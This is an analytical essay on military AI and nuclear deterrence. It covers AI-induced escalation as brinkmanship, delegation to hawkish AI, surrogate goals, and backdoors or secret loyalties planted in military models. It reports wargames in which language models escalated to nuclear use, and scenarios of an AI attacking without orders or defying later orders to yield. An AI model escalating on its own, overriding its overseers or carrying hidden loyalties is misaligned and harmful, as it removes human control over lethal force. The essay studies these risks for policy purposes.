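That compromise works for air bases but not for a threat to destroy cities. International law forbids attacks aimed at civilians, and many lawyers would apply this to nuclear retaliation. A state that wants its AI to refuse every unlawful order should expect it to refuse an order to destroy cities.

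## Escalation by AI as a threat that leaves something to chance

An AI that a state has trained never to refuse orders may make the opposite error and escalate without them. In the earlier model, the chance of an unordered strike only weakened deterrence. But strategists have argued since about 1960 that a state can benefit from a danger it does not fully control, if the danger lasts exactly as long as the rival resists. An AI that might start a war on its own could seem to be a danger of this kind.

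### Escalation that no government chose

Zatsepina distinguishes three kinds of escalation: deliberate, which a government intends; inadvertent, which it fails to foresee; and accidental. Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction or mistake, such as the Indian Air Force's firing of an unarmed missile into Pakistan in March 2022.

Escalation by the AI itself is a fourth kind, as when A's AI sank a warship it had orders only to shadow. Unlike most accidents, such an attack would probably happen again in the same situation, because its cause is in the model.

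AI can also contribute to the older kinds of escalation. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up escalation spirals and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. People would still decide to escalate, so this would be inadvertent escalation that AI made more likely.

### Threatening a risk instead of a war

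If states A and B can each destroy the other, B will not believe that A would deliberately start a nuclear war over an island, but B might believe that A would do something that could get out of hand. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) calls the second kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance".

History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's best-known illustration, in which two climbers are roped together beside a crevasse. One wants the other to give in, but a threat to jump is hard to believe because jumping would kill them both. The climber can instead move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger. In a crisis, a state can likewise raise the risk of nuclear war without deciding to start one, by putting its forces on alert, sending warships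 into a crowded strait or fighting a small conventional war.

A simple case puts numbers on this. Suppose that a state gains W if the other yields, loses Q if it yields itself, and loses D if the crisis ends in disaster. Let k be the chance of disaster if it holds on, and suppose the other side will yield if disaster doesn't come first. Holding on then brings (1 − k)W − kD on average, and yielding brings −Q. Holding on is better as long as:

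k < (W + Q) / (W + D)

With W = 10, Q = 10 and D = 990, the limit is 20/1,000, or 2%. At a risk of 1%, holding on has an average payoff of 0 and yielding has a payoff of −10, so the state should hold on. At 5%, the average payoff from holding on is −40, so it should yield. If the other side had only an even chance of giving way, and the state would yield if the other side didn't, the limit would fall to about 1%.

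A runs the same risk as B, so the outcome depends on which has the higher limit. If the island matters twice as much to A, so that A's W and Q are both 20, its limit is about 4%. A can then raise the risk to 3%, which it should accept and B should not.

The limit on how much risk a government will accept applies only to future risk. If each day of a crisis carries a 0.2% chance of disaster, ten days carry about 2%. But a government that has survived ten days no longer faces that 2%, and if it thinks its rival is about to give in, it has reason to hold on for another ten. Two governments that each accept only a small risk at any one time can therefore run a large total risk.

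### When neither side knows the other's limit

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into formal games in which two states can each raise the risk or quit, without knowing how much risk the other will bear. In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter first published in 1990, Powell (2009) explains that a state facing mutual destruction can still coerce its adversary by taking steps that make a massive nuclear attack more likely, instead of threatening to launch one deliberately.

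Suppose A thinks B's limit is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and considers a step that carries a 1.5% risk of disaster if B resists. If B's limit is 1%, B yields at once and A gains 10. If it is 3%, B resists, and A runs the risk and then gives way, losing 24.7 on average. A's expected loss from taking the step is about 7.4, which is better than losing 10 by yielding immediately, so A takes it. Half the time, both states run a 1.5% risk of disaster and A loses the island anyway. The more determined side can also lose such a contest if it overestimates the other's determination.

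Early models of brinkmanship gave military strength almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off between power and risk. In his model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. If forces run by AI carry an extra risk of escalation, the same reasoning suggests that a challenger would deploy fewer of them against such a defender.

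*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats brinkmanship as one of four models that apply in different circumstances. It fits crises in which leaders cannot fully control escalation but have little reason to use nuclear weapons first. If they also have strong reasons to strike first, the crisis is what the article calls a "firestorm". An AI that escalates by itself reduces leaders' control in either case, so it could produce a firestorm as easily as brinkmanship.

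### Whether an AI can supply the risk

A's AI can work as a threat that leaves something to chance only if B sees the risk, has some idea of its size and expects it to end if B yields.

An AI's tendency to escalate is hard for an adversary to see. The nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines in October 1962 gave Moscow no leverage because the US Navy did not know about them. A could announce that its AI is dangerous, but B might take this for a bluff. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, with different kinds of Russian nuclear threat. The public thought that threats to launch by automated means were more likely than other explicit threats to lead to accidental nuclear use, but the members of Parliament, whom a state would most need to frighten, did not. The survey concerned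 an automated launch system, though, not an AI that might escalate unprompted.

A also needs to know how large the risk is, because it bears the risk too. If A's limit is 2%, and it believes its AI adds 1% when the true figure is 10%, it is running five times the risk it would knowingly accept. The risk also differs from that of a climber slipping, because much of the uncertainty may come from B not knowing a fixed fact about the model. If B stole a copy and found that it never escalates, the threat would disappear. If B found that the AI always fires on ships within ten miles, the AI would work as a tripwire, and B would stay eleven miles away.

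The risk must also fall when B yields. The table uses the same numbers as before, with W = 10, Q = 10 and D = 990.

| Risk while B holds on | Risk after B yields | B's average if it holds on | B's average if it yields | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0 | −10 | Hold on |
| 5% | 0% | −40 | −10 | Yield |
| 5% | 3% | −40 | −39.4 | Yield, barely |
| 5% | 5% | −40 | −59 | Hold on |

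In the last row, B faces a 5% chance of disaster whatever it does, so yielding only loses it the island. Whenever the chance of disaster is the same either way, however high it is, holding on is better by (1 − k)(W + Q). With these numbers, B has a reason to yield only if doing so cuts the risk by at least about two percentage points. For the same reason, r − u was the quantity that mattered in the earlier model.

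A climber can step back from the edge as soon as the other gives in. An AI that A has lost control of cannot serve as this kind of threat, because A cannot switch it off once B yields. But if A can switch the AI off at any time, B may wait for A to back down. A would need a system that it can stop only after B yields, which raises the question of delegation as a commitment. The AI might also treat a concession by B as an opportunity and press harder, in which case yielding would increase the risk.

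The risks add up if both states field military AI that may not be reliably aligned. Suppose each government would rather yield than accept more than a 2% chance of disaster. If each state's AI brings a 1.5% chance, either one alone is below that limit, but together they bring about 3%. Both governments would then prefer yielding to holding on, though each would still do best if the other yielded first.

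### Uncertainty as a source of caution

An opposing view holds that B does not need to know any of this precisely, because uncertainty about a dangerous AI is enough to make B careful. James Johnson, a security researcher at the University of Aberdeen, makes a related point, reported by Jacobs in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*. He says that AI may strengthen deterrence by making threats appear more credible, though he is worried by how AI models behave in simulated crises.

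The arithmetic partly supports the view that uncertainty is enough. Suppose B thinks there is a 90% chance that A's AI adds only 0.1% to the risk of disaster and a 10% chance that it adds 25%. The average added risk is about 2.6%, which is above B's limit. B should therefore yield, even though it thinks the AI is probably almost harmless. An uncertain risk can influence B as much as a known one. The effect may be greatest before any crisis begins, when B can avoid the danger by keeping its fleet in port.

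But B's fear makes it careful only about acts it believes would provoke the AI, and the less predictable the AI is, the less B can tell which acts those are. Fear may also lead B to attack the AI's launchers before they fire. In the earlier model, this can be the better choice even for a state that wants nothing from A. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to produce caution if B has a safe alternative, such as staying in port, and cannot destroy the system it fears.

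### Language models in simulated crises

To test whether AI tends to escalate, researchers have mainly had language models play national leaders in invented crises. An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. All of them escalated in some form, and in rare cases a simulated nation used nuclear weapons. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* overstates this result by saying that all five were willing to recommend nuclear use. The models are long out of date, so the experiment now matters mostly as history. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused an earlier study's wargame and found that two simple, non-technical changes to it reduced escalation substantially.

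*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the best-known recent study. It had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

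The table shows how often each model reached a given step or a higher one. Each percentage is out of 14, because a model's game against itself counts twice.

| Highest step reached was at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
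| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that step twice because the simulation randomly raised some actions to a higher level. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or withdrawal. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions.

The widely quoted figure of 95% refers to two different counts in Payne's paper. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for the share in which at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, which was 20 of 21 matches. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?*,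 also says that models used tactical nuclear weapons in almost all games.

The second count may be slightly too high because it covers every action from tactical use upwards, including two that are only threats of a strategic strike. Payne writes that a state made such a threat three times when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If nobody used one later in those games, fewer than 95% of games involved a nuclear strike. Either way, the figure is the share of games in which at least one side reached that level, not the share of decisions in which the models chose nuclear use.

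### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne's simulation included a random danger much like the one Schelling described. Whenever a model took a nuclear step, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three levels higher. The program notified only the side whose action it had changed. Such replacements occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The program imposed these escalations, though Jacobs describes them as models exceeding what they had judged appropriate in their own reasoning.

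No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, much as Kennedy's advisers treated the shootdown over Cuba. Some models saw an advantage in the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

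Escalation seldom made opponents back down. They de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions. For tactical use or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 4 cases out of 28, or 14%, in another. Of 285 explicit conditional threats, 27% led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. Opponents did not reliably respond to restraint with restraint either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often held back, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it.

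This is weak evidence against Schelling, because the rules favoured escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side took the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear use wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring included no loss close to 990. If D were only 30 in the earlier formula, with W and Q still at 10, a state should hold on until the risk of disaster reaches 50%. Some scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear use, and one included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action".

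### Whether the model or the game causes the escalation

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame with a different result, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear use followed only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

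League and Dawson suggest that the escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whose essay they cite, blame training data that contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu.

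Whether a state can use its AI's escalation as a threat depends partly on why the AI escalates. If the AI escalates because of its objectives, state A can raise the risk by giving it an ambitious goal and lower the risk after state B yields, as Schelling's threat requires. But B may then expect A to lower the risk if A becomes frightened, even if B hasn't yielded. If the AI escalates because of its training data, A may be unable to lower the risk during a crisis, in which case B would gain little by yielding.

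### What simulations leave unknown

Payne says that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to give robust statistics for every finding. No people played the same games, so the games cannot show whether the models escalate more than human leaders would. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis, and he says the models were significantly more aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when Payne published. He expected newer models to replace the ones he tested, and those may escalate more or less.

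Unlike these players, a deployed military AI would usually help an officer or control a particular weapon under rules of engagement, and its developers might have trained it for that task. A model that recognizes it is in a game may also take risks that it would avoid in a real war, or hide a tendency that it would act on in a real war. B therefore cannot get a value for k from the simulations.

Payne's results for GPT-5.2 show how wrong a rival's estimate could be. The model reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference. But a rival that had tested the model only in open-ended games would have expected nuclear use in about one crisis in six.

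## Delegating to a hawkish AI in order to make a threat credible

A government may want to make a threat that it would not dare to carry out. One way to make the threat credible is to hand the decision to someone who would carry it out. This is strategic delegation, which means giving a decision to an agent with different preferences so that others expect different behaviour and adjust their own. It is a kind of commitment device, a step that removes one's own freedom to back down so that others believe a threat. State A could delegate to an AI that puts more weight on winning, or less on avoiding war, than A's leaders do.

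Schelling described this kind of delegation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He observed that extortionists employ thugs and sadists, and that a state can openly give authority to a military commander with well-known motives. The rival then expects a response that the state itself might shrink from.

The economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd worked out the logic for firms in a 1987 article, showing that an owner can earn more profit by rewarding the manager partly for sales. A manager who wants sales produces more, and the rival firm, expecting this, produces less. Suppose that two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 a unit, and that the price is 100 minus their total output. If both managers pursue profit alone, each firm earns 900. If only one owner rewards sales, and sets the reward to maximize profit, that firm earns about 1,013 and the other about 506. If both owners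 do this, each firm earns only 648.

Fershtman and Judd found the opposite when firms compete by setting prices. An aggressive manager then provokes the rival into cutting its prices, so owners prefer managers who care less about sales. Delegating to an aggressive agent helps only if the rival responds to aggression by retreating.

### A game of chicken

In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The table applies this game to a dispute over an island, using assumed numbers.

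| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0 for both | A loses 10, B gains 10 |
| A stands firm | A gains 10, B loses 10 | Both lose 1,000 |

If neither government knows what the other will do, each can sensibly stand firm only about 1% of the time. At that rate, standing firm and yielding both lead to an average loss of 0.1.

Now suppose A gives the decision to an AI that always stands firm, and B can see this and knows A cannot reverse it. B loses 10 if it yields and 1,000 if it stands firm, so it yields and A gains 10. If B has given its decision to a similar AI, both lose 1,000.

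If B sees A's AI before deploying its own, it should not deploy one. Each state therefore has a reason to deploy first, and a state in a hurry is likely to test its AI less. If both build in secret, building is worthwhile only for a state that thinks there is a less than 1% chance that the other has built one too.

Poor testing harms A because the AI may strike even after B has yielded. If it does so with probability u, A's average result is 10(1 − u) − 1,000u, which falls to zero when u is about 1%. At 0.5% A still gains about 5 on average, and at 2% it loses about 10. B yields in all these cases, because standing firm makes a clash certain. Delegation therefore stops benefiting A long before B stops yielding. If the AI had a 0.1% chance each year of striking without cause, and only one dispute arose in about ten years, the accumulated risk would cancel A's whole gain from that dispute.

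The limit is higher for a state that expects to lose. If A would otherwise have to yield and lose 10, delegation is worth the risk until u reaches about 2%. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, likewise expect that states doing badly in a conventional war may be tempted to automate nuclear launch.

It is hard to say whether such an AI is aligned to its state, because the state's wishes may change. When A's command delegates to the AI, it wants the AI to stand firm whatever happens, but it may want the AI to yield once war is hours away. An AI that still stands firm follows the original intention but defies the later one. The threat works only if a later order to yield would have no effect, so A has to deliberately give up the ability to stop its own AI.

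### Showing the rival a machine that nobody can stop

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will destroy life on Earth if nuclear weapons hit the country, and that nobody can switch off. The Americans learn of it only after one of their generals has sent bombers on his own authority. Strangelove, the president's adviser, points out that the machine is useless as a deterrent if the Soviets keep it secret. The Soviet ambassador replies that his leader had meant to announce it the following Monday. (The Soviets kept the real Perimeter system secret too.)

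Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggested in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that states might threaten to automate nuclear launch to gain an advantage over their adversaries. A driver in a game of chicken can throw out the steering wheel to show that he can no longer swerve, but a state cannot so easily show that it has handed a launch decision to software. Schwartz and Horowitz later argued that a state would be highly unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Rivals also know that leaders dislike giving up control over such decisions, and that a state could get the benefit of automation without the danger by falsely claiming to have automated.

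Sharing the code would not be enough to convince B anyway. B has to believe that the AI is hawkish as well as in charge, and if the AI is a trained model, its code reveals little about how it will behave in a crisis. B would also have to rule out a hidden off switch or an officer with the authority to cut the power, and A could replace the model the day after an inspection.

A state still has some ways to make the claim believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a demonstration of the system, private messages to the target, or public statements that would embarrass the leader if they proved false. In their later essay they add that a claim may be easier to believe from an autocrat known to distrust his army. The rival's spies may also find out whether the claim is true, and a state caught lying will have more trouble being believed next time.

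B may yield without much proof that A has delegated to a hawkish AI. Suppose B loses 10 by yielding. If B stands firm, it gains 10 if A is bluffing and gives way, but loses 1,000 in a clash if A is not bluffing. B should then yield if it thinks the chance that A has delegated is above about 2%. If B would lose only 50 in a clash, as in a limited conventional fight, the threshold rises to about 33%. A doubtful claim can therefore work in a nuclear crisis and fail in a smaller one. But if states lose nothing by making such claims, every state will make them, and B will learn nothing from hearing one.

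Scholars of bargaining look for signals that a bluffing state would not want to send. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, distinguish sunk costs, which a state bears whatever happens next, from tying hands, which hurts the state only if it backs down. Autonomous weapons are cheap to deploy and put no soldiers at risk. Sterbenz and Trager argue that sending them can make a threat credible to a weak opponent, since the stronger state could fight with little loss. Against an opponent that can do great damage in return, they expect states will still need costly signals, such as troops stationed where an attack would kill them. An AI that a state could not recall would be an extreme case of tied hands, but most autonomous weapons can be recalled.

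### A tripwire in Korea

American troops in South Korea work partly as a tripwire. They could not stop a full invasion by themselves, but their deaths would make it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines that Congress replaces these troops with robots. Nobody would mourn the robots, so South Korea might have less trust in the American promise to defend it.

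Leys considers a "doomsday device approach" as a remedy. The United States could program weapons in the region to strike North Korea if, for example, enough of its troops crossed the border. The weapons would cut all contact with their commanders once triggered, to convince South Korea that Washington would not call off the strike. Leys warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise might set them off and start a war that nobody wanted.

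Under this design, Washington can still switch the weapons off until they decide to strike, and it would have strong reason to do so as North Korean troops massed at the border. To rule that out, the United States would have to cut contact earlier, perhaps when a crisis begins. But then it could not call off the weapons if the crisis ended peacefully or a sensor failed.

In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships and then loses its communications satellites. Two weeks later the two countries agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that has not received word of it sinks a Chinese cruiser. China breaks off the talks when American officials admit they cannot recall the rest. Using the submersibles made the American threat believable, but it also meant that the United States could not keep its promise to stop. As in brinkmanship, the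 state needs a machine that it can stop only once the rival yields. A lock that lets the state stop the machine only on evidence of the rival's withdrawal might achieve this, but the AI or its sensors would have to recognize a withdrawal correctly.

### Automated threats and British opinion

The best direct evidence on whether automation makes threats work comes from three survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, published in *International Organization* in January 2026. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024.

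In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain is bound to help defend as a fellow NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents to the first survey were also told that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The two later surveys left this out because a real system might have an override. Each member of the public judged one threat, while each MP judged both, in random order.

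The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the threat that Putin controlled.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

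In the 2023 survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the other threat. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz call the shifts of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". In their essay, they report that the public's gain in belief was over 13 points, slightly more than the 12.3 points in the article's first survey.

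The results for MPs fit the theory badly. If automation works by tying the leader's hands, it should have made MPs readier to back down by making a nuclear strike seem more likely. MPs were readier to back down after the automated threat, but they put the chance of a strike at about 39% for both threats. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and may have wanted to avoid the worst case. Alternatively, MPs may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could point to something as alarming as an automated launch system. Neither explanation has been tested, and the difference between the two threats shrinks to 0.18 of a point when measured on the full seven-point scale of support.

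The scenario also removed the hardest part of the problem by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real government would have to judge Putin's claim for itself, and might well doubt it. Respondents also did not have to decide whether Britain should build its own automated system, which is the response that turns an advantageous delegation into a clash.

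### What changed between the preprint and the article

The May 2025 preprint, *Out of the Loop*, compared three threats, one vague and two explicit. Every respondent first read the vague threat, a warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, and then one or both of the explicit threats. The article focuses on the explicit threats and covers the vague one in its appendix.

Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that automation would provoke a backlash, making the public feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. In the published article, they report no significant effect of automation on any of these. They suggest that any nuclear threat already made people feel so threatened that automation could add little.

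In the preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz did find a backlash, but only compared with the vague warning. Both explicit threats produced it, so the open mention of nuclear weapons probably caused it. They did not ask the MPs these questions, for lack of space.

In the preprint, making the threat explicit also raised the perceived risk of nuclear use more than automating it did. In the first survey, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. MPs put the chance at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1% after the automated one. Putin could have gained most of this effect by making an explicit threat in a speech, without giving up any control over his weapons.

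### Giving the AI something harmless to protect

An AI that bargains for a state also becomes a target for threats. Making it stubborn is one defence, but a stubborn AI gains at the rival's expense, so the rival has a reason to build one too. Surrogate goals are meant to avoid this. The state gives its AI an extra goal of preventing something that wouldn't really harm the state, and opponents can then threaten that instead.

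*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's company unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

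Suppose an AI gives in to 95% of threats, and its owner loses 10 each time. The opponent carries out the other 5%, doing 1,000 in damage each time. The owner then loses an average of 59.5 per threat. If every threat is against the surrogate, the owner loses only the 9.5 from giving in. The opponent gains as much as before, so it has no reason to object.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can hold such a goal. They used 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the AI's user. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model should respond to the surrogate threat exactly as it did to the ordinary one, and should ignore the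 pointless one. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions against this.

They compared four methods:

- Prompting, which explains surrogate goals to the model and asks it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the right responses.
- A three-step procedure, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it stands for, and responds to the rewritten version. Each step runs separately, so the model does not know at the last step that the threat was harmless.
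- The same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, with the three-step procedure a close second and simple prompting far behind. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. When the researchers gave the models 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed their choices by roughly 1% to 5%. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and prompting by over 10% if the models had no chance to reason first. A military AI that wasted resources protecting its decoys could do more harm than an AI that wasted them protecting banknotes.

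The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may do better, but they may also more easily detect that the threat they are answering is harmless.

In a military version, A might teach its AI to value a set of empty decoy satellites as highly as a city. But attacking a suitable surrogate has to be as bad for B as attacking the real target, and destroying a city would bring retaliation and worldwide outrage that destroying empty satellites would not. B would therefore threaten the satellites more readily, and A's AI would give in more often. With the numbers above, A would still be better off unless B made more than six times as many threats. Surrogate goals also don't protect against an attack that B makes for its own sake,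 such as a first strike on A's missiles.

B must also believe that the AI cares about the satellites, which is as hard to prove as hawkishness. A's ministers do not care about them and could overrule the AI when B threatens the satellites. If B expects this, it will go back to threatening cities.

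## Hidden backdoors and doubts about the loyalty of a deterrent force

A military AI may refuse an order or open fire because of an accident of training, or because someone arranged for it to do so. Suppose A's AI holds back its missiles after B attacks the island. If training gave the AI a reluctance to kill that nobody intended, it was misaligned by accident. If B's agents secretly trained it to stand down whenever a certain phrase appeared in its messages, it had a backdoor, which is planted hidden behaviour that an outsider can trigger. If one of A's own generals made it put his wishes above the president's, it had a secret loyalty to a faction inside the state.

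B could use a cyberattack to delete the president's order on its way to the AI, and A could prevent this by securing its network. But if B used one to plant a backdoor in the model, the backdoor would remain in every copy after A had secured the network. The Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk, but the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude are not a backdoor, because the company is open about them.

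A secret loyalty does not need a trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report by the think tank IAPS, describes the most sophisticated kind, in which a model works out for itself how to serve the attacker and adapts to avoid detection. According to the report, current models lack the awareness and independence for this but may soon have them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses on a country's own leaders, who might build military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. If B learned that A's AI served a faction, the chances of retaliation (r) and of an unprovoked strike (u) would depend partly on what the faction wanted.

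Researchers have shown it is possible to plant backdoors and secret loyalties in language models. Testing does not reliably find them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that secret loyalties can already escape audits that look only at a model's answers.

### Trusting the supplier

A state that buys a commercial model has to trust everyone who could have changed it, including the developer's staff, the firms that supplied its data and the contractors who adapted it. Militaries already use commercial AI, including Claude in the campaign against Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the firm Rhombus won a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. IAPS points out that military adoption gives adversaries more reason to compromise commercial models, and that AI companies may underestimate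 the threat from their own insiders. Avin and Amadae note that a state might try to become a supplier of components for its adversary's military.

Some states have secretly tampered with equipment or software that others relied on. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which several US federal departments used. The US government identified the hackers as Russian intelligence. In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon because Israeli agents had put explosives in them before Hezbollah bought them.

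The evidence is weaker for a 2018 Bloomberg story, cited by Avin and Amadae, that China had hidden tiny chips in servers bound for American companies. Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly confirmed it. None of these cases involved a nuclear force or a trained model. They show that states will spend years getting inside an adversary's equipment, and that buyers often fail to notice.

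Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, considers components such as semiconductors the most dangerous route into a nuclear arsenal. A state with lasting access to many different weapons might risk a first strike, though she thinks such access would be extremely rare and take years to arrange. If one AI model controlled every launcher, a single successful change to that model could affect them all.

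### Four combinations of belief

Until someone gives a launch order, A and B act on their beliefs about a backdoor, whether or not one exists. Suppose again that B would gain 10 by attacking and lose 100 if struck, and that an untampered AI would retaliate with probability 0.9. If B is 95% sure that it can switch the AI off, its estimate of r, the probability of retaliation, falls to 0.045.

| What A and B believe | r, as B sees it | u, as B sees it | Temptation to strike first |
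|---|---|---|---|
| A trusts its AI, and B does not think it has a backdoor | 0.9 | Unchanged | No more than before |
| A trusts its AI, and B thinks it has a backdoor | 0.045 | Unchanged | Strong for B |
| A suspects a backdoor, and B does not think it has one | 0.9 | Higher if A loosens its launch rules | Some for A, and for B if u rises |
| A suspects a backdoor, and B thinks it has one | Above 0.045, since A may have fixed it | Higher if A loosens its launch rules | Possibly strong for both |

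If neither state thinks B has a backdoor, deterrence works as usual, even if a third country has planted one.

If B believes in the backdoor and A does not, B expects to gain 5.5 on average by attacking, so it attacks. If B is right, A's threat fails and A alone suffers. If B is wrong, it loses 80 on average instead of gaining 5.5, and it has started a war it would have avoided had it known the truth. This combination of beliefs is the most dangerous, because A does not know that it needs to correct B's mistake.

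B's confidence that A cannot fire also makes a crisis more dangerous before anyone fires. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a state that would win or lose 10 over the island and lose 990 in a disaster should accept at most a 2% risk of disaster. If B is 95% sure that A cannot fire, its expected loss in a disaster falls to about 50, and it should accept a risk of up to about 34%. A still expects B to back down at 2%. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) see this mismatch as the main danger of secret attacks on nuclear command systems, because one side knows it need not back down while the other relies on a deterrent that no longer works. They assume that the attacker is right about its advantage, but an attacker that was wrong would be just as unwilling to back down.

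B could easily be wrong to think its backdoor works. A may have retrained its model, B's agents may have exaggerated their success, or A may have found the backdoor and left a harmless imitation as a trap. B cannot test the backdoor on A's real forces without risking discovery. Even visible failures may mislead it. The New Republic credits American efforts to stop missiles before launch with spoiling North Korean tests during Barack Obama's presidency, but new missiles often fail anyway, so a saboteur could mistake ordinary faults for its own success. Lindsay also warns, in the Munk School's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, that the difficulty of gaining covert control over nuclear command systems "cannot be overstated".

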